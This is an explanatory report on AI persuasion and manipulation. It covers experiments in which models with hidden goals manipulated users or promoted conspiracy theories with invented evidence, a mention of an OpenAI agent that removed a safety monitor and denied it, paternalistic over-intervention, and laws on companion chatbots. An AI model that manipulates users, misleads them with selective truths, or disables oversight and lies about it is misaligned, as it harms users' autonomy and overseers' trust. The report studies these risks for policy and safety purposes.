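When a popular chatbot gives millions of people the same misleading answer, its developer can correct it for all of them at once. To do so, the developer has to notice the problem, change the model or the product around it, and check that the change helped. Measuring whether the model writes differently after a change is fairly easy, but finding out whether its users are better off takes experiments with people.

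### Testing for manipulation before release

Google DeepMind has run experiments of this kind on its model Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and gave each of them one of three tasks. Some considered a national policy. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. The rest chose between two food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that might leave them groggy and a slower, less risky one.

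About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiment compares the effects of conversation and reading when both are slanted.

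Participants then stated their view again and had two chances to act on it. Depending on the subject, one was to sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and the other was to give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign, back their investment or try the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Subject | More common after talking to the AI than after reading the cards | Did instructions to manipulate add anything? |
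|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Firmer views, reversed views, signing a petition | No detectable difference |
| Money | Firmer views, reversed views, staking the bonus | Only for firmer views |
| Health | Reversed views, but only with the model told to manipulate | Yes, for reversed views |

In the health study, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to make people's views firmer. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical topics. The cards were also unusually effective there, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers.

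An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Nobody had asked the second model to manipulate, so its result should concern any company that gives its chatbot a sales target.

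More cues didn't reliably mean more influence. The instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but had no detectable effect on people's conclusions about policy. People changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged other groups. These correlations are hard to interpret, since the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it suggests that filtering out manipulative phrases would make a model more respectful but perhaps no less influential.

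The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely to sign up or pay for something, even though their views were less likely to become firmer. A company that tested its model only on American politics would have learned little about how it affects savers in India.

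Google published the first results of this work in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for deciding whether a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. The useful result for that decision is how much more often people change their minds with the AI than without it. If, for example, 30% of people who read the cards reverse their view, compared with 45% of those who talk to the model, the odds of reversal rise from 0.43 to 0.82, an odds ratio of 1.9. The company still has to decide how large a ratio should delay a release. It also has to extrapolate from small bonuses to serious harm, because researchers can't ethically cause the harm itself.

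Tests for manipulation also cover only the abilities their designers thought to include. In the talk on the AI Security Institute's work, Gausen describes games with 16,000 people who had a reason to keep information from their partner if that partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. A model could have this skill and still score low on tests of whether it uses guilt and false urgency. Tests with simulated users are cheaper, but Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated people than with real ones.

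### Telling a model to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a simple safeguard: instructing a chatbot to use only accurate claims in its arguments. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Participants in the 2024 study, by contrast, already believed such theories.

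In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against one. In the second experiment, the ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had almost the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. OpenAI's safeguards evidently either weren't designed for this kind of request or failed to detect it.

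The third experiment added the accuracy instruction. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. The share of the model's supporting claims that an AI fact-checker rated as clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and they contradicted the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

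Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these failures to comply, but the averages suggest a more even split. The overall average rise of 4.5 points implies that belief rose by about 7.8 points in the remaining 85% of conversations (0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.5). On that estimate, weaker persuasion accounts for roughly four of the seven points by which the effect shrank, and non-compliance for the other three. The split is rough because the model probably failed to comply when the theories were least plausible.

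The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. A chatbot can correctly say that a government once ran secret experiments on its own citizens, and let the reader conclude that it must still be doing so. Philosophers and psychologists call this *paltering*, misleading people with the truth. Fact-checking each claim may not catch it, because every claim can be true.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models from four companies and gave them permission to invent evidence.

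| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to promote it | Its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 ignored its instructions and argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and refused outright in 15.6%. This shows that a capable model can resist instructions to mislead people, though the experiment can't show which part of OpenAI's training produced this behaviour. The other three results show that a safeguard can be narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful positions in FAR.AI's tests, yet its successor readily promoted conspiracy theories.

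Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers debriefed the people the chatbot had misled, and the false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. However, the correction came within minutes, from people who knew exactly what the chatbot had said. A propagandist won't issue a correction, and a company may not know that a user needs one.

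Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote social media posts about their theory but did not publish them. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory raised that proportion by at most nine points, which could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately suspect, which might limit how far a false belief spreads.

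### From instructions to training

The company that runs a chatbot can easily delete an instruction to be accurate. Training can protect users even when the instructions are bad, as GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests, but it can also replace one harmful behaviour with another. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their training data, a model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of their trips.

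In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues also proposed using a second model to screen replies for manipulation, training models on feedback that penalises it, and inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of it. They planned to develop these proposals later. The Google experiments since then give reason to expect only modest benefits from screening, though it would still be worth having if manipulation is wrong whether or not it succeeds.

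### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October 2026 version, which is organised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty applies to the model's knowledge, actions and confidence.

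One rule directly concerns sycophancy. Users and developers may ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't choose one based on a guess about what they want to hear. Another rule concerns memory. In an example from Loupia (2026), *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must leave the pregnancy out of the message.

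An earlier version of the Spec, reposted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, also sets firmer limits. It rules out using OpenAI's models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds these red lines unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most of the other rules as defaults that users and developers can change.

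Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the Spec's October update widened the difference. The update also removed instructions to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI classed these as style guidance, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

The difference between rules and character matters for influence because manipulation takes many forms. A rule such as "don't claim to have feelings" is easy to test, but a model could follow it and still make a lonely user feel guilty in some other way. A model with good character might avoid both, but it is harder to define good character and to check whether training has produced it. OpenAI has moved some way towards relying on character. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial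 AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, which is hard to reconcile with any rule about honesty. The conspiracy experiments are a more systematic check, and GPT-5.2 did well on them, but they covered only one kind of dishonesty in one type of conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on the same experiments, so a published commitment to good character doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every situation either.

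To address dependence, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise *emotional reliance* and to encourage contact with other people and professionals. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on this and other sensitive conversations, and an update on 3 October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

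If 10 in every 100 sensitive conversations had contained a bad reply before the update, between 2 and 3.5 would have contained one afterwards. That would be a large improvement, but OpenAI both set the standard and ran the evaluation, with clinicians reviewing replies. The figure also doesn't measure what users did after reading the replies. A reply that suggests phoning a friend meets the standard even if the user phones nobody, or feels rejected and moves to a companion app that never makes such suggestions. OpenAI could test the effect on users by randomly assigning some of them to the new version and asking both groups a few months later how much time they spend with friends.

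### Labels, pauses and other design choices

Developers can also change the product around the model. The evidence for such changes varies a great deal in quality.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label showing that an AI wrote the text | Randomised experiments | Little or no reduction in influence |
| General warning that the AI is biased or makes mistakes | Randomised experiments | No help with slanted writing suggestions, some help with a sorting task |
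| Correction of specific false claims | Belief measured before and after the correction | Belief fell below its starting point |
| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | Four-week randomised trial | Less attachment than with moderately warm models |
| Questioning a decision before carrying it out | Experiment with a scripted assistant | Fewer people went through with any version of it |
| Reminders to take a break | Correlations between heavy use and loneliness | Unclear whether less use would help |
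| Letting users correct an agent's memory | Tests on models | The mistaken claim usually lost little influence |

A label identifies the author of an argument but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Readers can, and perhaps should, judge a claim such as "jet fuel can weaken steel" on its merits, whoever made it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label lowered people's trust in the advice but not its effect on them, and "Sponsored" labels on books did little either. Labels may still be worth having because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, but labels shouldn't be treated as protection against persuasion.

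Corrections worked better than warnings, perhaps because they gave people something specific to reconsider. But they are harder to provide, because somebody has to identify the false claim and reach the person who believed it. When a chatbot has misled someone with true statements, there is no false claim to correct.

#### Limits on human-like behaviour

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, says the company wants ChatGPT to be warm and helpful without trying to form emotional bonds with users. It also doesn't want ChatGPT to have an invented life story, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence.

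The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues supports limiting such behaviour, but it found the most attachment with moderately warm models. A company that toned down an extremely warm companion might therefore increase attachment when it meant to reduce it. The trial also varied several human-like behaviours together, so it can't show which of them OpenAI should restrict.

Making AI systems colder also has a drawback, because companions relieved loneliness better than purely practical assistants did. Flattery needs a separate remedy, since it worked just as well in a machine-like tone.

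#### Pauses and questions

A chatbot can also prompt users to reflect before they act. In an example from the Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user wants to send an angry email. The model can mention that they might regret it and help them think it over.

A sensible friend would do this, but Yang's experiment shows the risk of overdoing it. Far fewer people sent any letter when the scripted assistant openly resisted than when it complied. Some may have been glad of the delay, and others may have given up. To tell whether a question protects people or wears them down, researchers would have to ask them later which choice they were happier with.

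The case for break reminders depends on whether time with a chatbot is itself harmful. The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show whether it is, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more. If so, a reminder would interrupt the conversation without making the user less lonely. It might still help a user who has lost track of time or is spiralling into a delusion, because many of the worst conversations in the Claude data became more extreme as they went on.

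#### Control over memory

Companies may lose less than they assume by turning off memory entirely, at least for conversation, since access to earlier chats didn't make models more likeable in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Turning it off would also remove one source of undue agreement. But memory is much of what makes an agent useful for booking travel or managing email, so users need a way to manage what the agent keeps.

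Being able to delete a note helps only if users know that it is affecting their answers. As Mowshowitz describes the new Spec, the model should where possible use what it remembers silently or naturally, which makes the note's influence harder to notice. Most people would find it tiresome to hear "because you told me in March that you dislike early flights" before every suggestion. But someone whose passing remark has become a fixed preference may never discover why the agent stopped offering morning flights. An agent could show on request which notes it had used, which would keep the conversation smooth and still let the user find the mistake.

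### Restraint and revenue

A safeguard that drives users away is easier to announce than to keep. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The commitment addresses the right problem, but outsiders can't easily check it because they can't see what a company rewards in training. OpenAI also sells advertising and subscriptions, and both bring in more money when people keep coming back.

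Users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so they may not reward restraint. They can also prefer a chatbot that misleads them. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants found the chatbot that promoted their theory more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after using it. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores would have kept the chatbot that promoted the theory.

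Gausen draws a related lesson from the trial of warm and cold models. If companies train models on what people like at first, they may select features that harm those people later. One remedy is to measure outcomes later, for instance by asking users after three months whether they are glad they spent the time. These ratings would be too slow and too few to train a model on every reply, but a company could use them to choose between two finished versions.

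Restraint and commercial interest don't always conflict. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment were slightly less willing to recommend it, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A company that sells an agent to businesses also has reason to care whether the agent's bookings are honest, because a finance department will check the invoices. Restraint is least likely to be profitable when users enjoy the influence and nobody else is checking, as with a companion app whose messages plead with users to stay.

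### When protection becomes paternalism

A developer that protects people from influence has to decide what is good for them, which is also a form of influence. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening about his wife. His daughter is relieved that he has someone to talk to, and he knows it is a machine. If the chatbot starts suggesting a bereavement group each time, the policy behind it may be sound for people in his position, but it treats him as a patient, and he might reasonably object that this is none of the company's business.

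The figures on overreliance partly support this objection. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance about six times as often as signs of harm, so a safeguard triggered by overreliance would interrupt at least five conversations without signs of harm for every one with them.

OpenAI's Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have already made. With the angry email, it can suggest waiting until morning, but it should help if the user still wants to send it.

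Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The email example is fairly easy, because the user can decide again in the morning with a clear head. A harder case is a woman who has come to trust only her chatbot and may calmly choose every day to continue that way. Respecting her decision could mean accepting the chatbot's influence on it, but overruling her would mean trusting the company's judgement over hers.

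The paternalism objection applies much more strongly to safeguards that restrict what users can do, such as refusing to draft a message or steering someone towards a therapist they didn't ask for, than to those that restrict the company's own product. Stopping a companion from pleading with users who say goodnight, or banning hidden sales instructions, only removes pressure on the user. Developers could adopt product restrictions like these without much worry about paternalism, and make restrictions on users a default that users can turn off, perhaps with a day's delay so that they don't do it in the middle of a crisis.

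Even accuracy, which looks like the safest value for a company to impose because hardly anyone wants false information, requires somebody to decide what is accurate. The fact-checker in the conspiracy experiments rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true, with the rest in between. A model that argued against every theory would have helped most of those people but misled a few, who could not easily have told that they were being misled.

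## What do laws and public bodies require?

Without a law, a company that earns money by keeping people talking to its companion app has little reason to stop the app from pleading with them to stay. As of December 2026, the European Union bans the most harmful AI manipulation, and California and New York regulate companion chatbots. Broader European rules on manipulative design and on chatbots for children are still proposals, and several bills are pending in the US Congress.

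### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, has prohibited some practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI systems only when four conditions are all met: someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU; the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; the technique materially distorts people's behaviour; and that behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

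The EU AI Act doesn't define the subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques that its ban covers. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as an image flashed too briefly to see. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the wider wording to amendments from the European Parliament. The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as typically exploiting a bias or psychological weakness, and deceptive ones as presenting false or misleading information. A technique can count even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it. The ban therefore avoids a problem for philosophers who define manipulation as covert, which is that open nagging can also seem manipulative.

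The rule also covers manipulation that nobody intended. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they win approval from human raters. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. This could matter a great deal, because most companies will describe manipulation they didn't plan as incidental.

A technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the European Commission lets them look at one individual when the manipulation was personalised. The Commission also points to consumer law, where courts have held that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting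 way, so a chatbot that misleads people with true statements may still break the rules.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Because the ban requires significant harm, it doesn't cover a lot of manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort, though many philosophers would still object to the method.

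Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. Here authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make one. The European Commission leaves loneliness off this list on the grounds that anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it could still break the first ban.

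National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

### A companion that pleads

Suppose Ines, who is 34 and has just moved to a new city, talks to an AI companion every evening. Whenever she says goodnight, it replies that it will be alone in the dark until she comes back, and she usually stays another half hour. Eight months later she sleeps five hours a night, no longer sees her colleagues after work, and is depressed.

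The European Commission describes two AI companions that resemble hers. One uses emotional cues that make people dependent on it and could lead to suicidal behaviour, so the ban may apply. The other is also human-like and engaging, but it remains legal because it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

The technique would be fairly easy to establish in Ines's case. Chat logs would show the companion's pleas, and it doesn't matter that she can see what it is doing. The app's maker might argue that the model learned to plead from romantic fiction, but that argument would look weak if the company had compared several versions of the app and kept the one with the longest sessions.

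It would be harder to show that the pleas distorted her behaviour in the sense the Act requires. The experiment De Freitas describes is good evidence that such tactics keep people engaged for longer. But Ines knows what time it is and how she will feel in the morning, so the company could argue that she made an informed choice to stay up.

The harm would be hardest to prove. The move could explain her depression and her empty evenings, and these could explain why she talks to the companion so much. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control. Research on companions doesn't settle whether the companion caused the harm, because the evidence linking heavy use to loneliness is mostly correlational. An experiment could remove the pleas for a random half of users and compare the two groups' sleep and mood a few months later, but only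 the company could easily run it. An authority can act before any harm occurs, but it still needs grounds for considering harm likely.

The ban would therefore probably apply to a companion whose logs showed it urging people in crisis to stay, but it might not apply to an app that made thousands of people lose some sleep. The case would be stronger if Ines were 13, because the authority wouldn't have to prove that the pleas impaired an informed decision, and the Commission recommends a precautionary approach when children are involved.

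In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people sue over harm caused by AI systems. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, part of the causal link that claimants would struggle to prove.

### A code for the most advanced models

The AI Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to a few providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, alongside risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control over a model. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess it again.

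The code mainly covers manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it fits a propaganda campaign much better than it fits Ines's companion. Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Google's experiments on manipulation could supply evidence for assessing that risk, but the code doesn't set an odds ratio at which a company must hold back a model.

### When the harm is a bad purchase

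If an agent steered Helen to a flight that cost £110 more than necessary, her loss would almost certainly be too small for the AI Act's ban to apply, even if she lived in the EU. Consumer law fits better. A 2005 EU directive prohibits misleading practices that lead people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't, and authorities only have to show that a practice is likely to have this effect.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new law would ban businesses from running online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Authorities wouldn't have to prove significant harm, so the rule could cover Ines's case as well as Helen's, if courts accept that a chatbot's messages are part of its interface. The Commission could also add designs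 to a list of practices that are always unfair. The European Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

The Commission's proposal leaves out a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment had favoured one. The proposal bans adverts based on profiling only when a business knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the business uses sensitive data such as health information.

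The proposal also covers AI agents that act for people. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. For instance, The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that people would get the option to disable addictive features such as endless scrolling. This option helps people who already want to cut down, but Ines might never look for it.

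### Companions and children

The State of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet someone's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition may cover general-purpose chatbots, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that someone is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and, during a continuing conversation, remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

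That law does not prohibit an AI companion from pleading with users to stay when they say goodnight. Few users may talk long enough to see the reminder. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, although a teenager attached to a companion might talk for much longer.

FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also lists New York's law among the first on companion chatbots. The law requires a similar protocol for suicidal users and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. Both requirements apply to users of all ages.

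California's 2025 law protects minors only if the operator knows their age, which gives operators a reason not to find out. The state closed this gap in September 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act the same month. It would require AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

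Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The four-week trial of warm and cold models by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such testing is possible but slow, since a test of a single conversation would have missed most of the attachment. The participants were adults, and a company that ran the same trial on children would deliberately expose some of them to the features it suspected were harmful.

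China's internet regulator addressed pleading more directly in its draft rules of December 2025, which required AI companions to offer an easy way to exit and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to leave. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

In the United States, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a gap left by Congress. Several federal bills would fill that gap nationally. The bipartisan SAFE KIDS Act would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Addictive Design Act would ban specific features for minors, including avatars and the "typing" bubbles that make software look like a person writing a message. Companies that broke the ban could pay up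 to $5,000 for each minor affected, according to IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026).

| Rule | Status | Main duty | Who can act on it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Suicide protocol; reminders for known minors | Injured people, through the courts | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's companion law | In force | Suicide protocol; reminders for everyone | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
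| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | No features likely to make minors emotionally dependent | European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | No manipulative interfaces | National authorities and European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover in Commission cases |

Under the California law, the minimum award would be $30,000 if a court treated 30 missed reminders as 30 violations. But the person suing would first have to show that the missing reminders had injured them, which raises much of the same difficulty as in Ines's case.

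### Investigations and lawsuits

Public bodies can also act under older laws. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they assess and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. An inquiry isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but the FTC can demand internal documents, which may include the kind of product tests Ines would need as evidence.

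Families have also sued. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The company agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

The laws on companions barely address what happens to years of intimate conversations when a company fails. This question arose when Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will go to the buyer, apart from the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who confided in a companion may therefore find that a company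 they never chose holds their conversations.

### Free speech, vagueness and enforcement

The US constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and Character.AI argued in the Florida case that its chatbot's output deserved this protection. The judge wasn't prepared to agree at that early stage. If higher courts eventually do, a duty to let users leave a conversation would still be much easier to defend than a law against chatbots arguing for a particular policy, because only the law against arguing would restrict what people can hear.

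Rules for children can also restrict families. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) makes this objection to another federal bill. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age verification and bans. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could create inconsistent rules that are hard to comply with and fail to protect children.

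Vagueness is a bigger problem for rules about relationships than for rules about reminders. FPF notes that a company may not know whether repeated conversations with a customer amount to a "sustained" relationship under California's law, and "emotional dependencies" is even vaguer. A cautious company might respond by removing features that comfort people. But precise rules are easy to get around. A company forced to remove its typing bubble could display "Mia is thinking about you" instead. The Digital Fairness Act's combination of a general ban and a list that the Commission can update seems a sensible compromise, although businesses would have to keep up with changes to the list.

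Age checks can be easy to evade and can put users' privacy at risk. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that Australian teenagers have found fairly easy ways around their country's social media ban, and that an industry group expects large collections of identity data to attract criminals. Euractiv describes an alternative in which services estimate age from behaviour or bank card information. For a chatbot, this could mean analysing private conversations. Under Adam's Law, a company could avoid the checks by treating all its users as minors, which would protect adults' privacy but limit what they can do.

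### Proposals that go further

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of thought, which the European Commission lists among the rights that Article 5 of the AI Act upholds. Some human rights lawyers want this right to directly limit how technology companies influence people. It could then protect people whom an AI system manipulated without causing significant harm. But courts would have to decide which kinds of influence interfere with thought, and philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins.

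Another proposal is for review boards to approve experiments on users before companies run them, as university ethics committees do for research. In the secret Reddit experiment, the researchers didn't follow changes that the university's committee had recommended, so a company's board would need the power to stop a test. The board couldn't examine every change to a button, but it could start with tests that might make people more attached to a chatbot.

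Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and a similar *duty of loyalty* could apply to companies that supply AI advisers and agents. The duty would fit Helen's case well, because an agent that hid its commission would plainly breach it. Instructing an agent to be loyal doesn't always work, so the company would still have to check its agent's bookings. The duty is harder to apply to Ines's companion. Ines wants comfort tonight but also needs sleep, and someone would have to decide which of the two a loyal companion must serve.

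Independent audits would do most to solve the problem of proof. An auditor with access to a company's training rewards and product tests could find out whether the company had kept the pleading because it lengthened sessions. LaCasse reports that the KIDS Act would require very large platforms to show that their services are safe for minors and to submit new products to an independent auditor. However, an auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient, and auditors still have no agreed test for emotional dependence.
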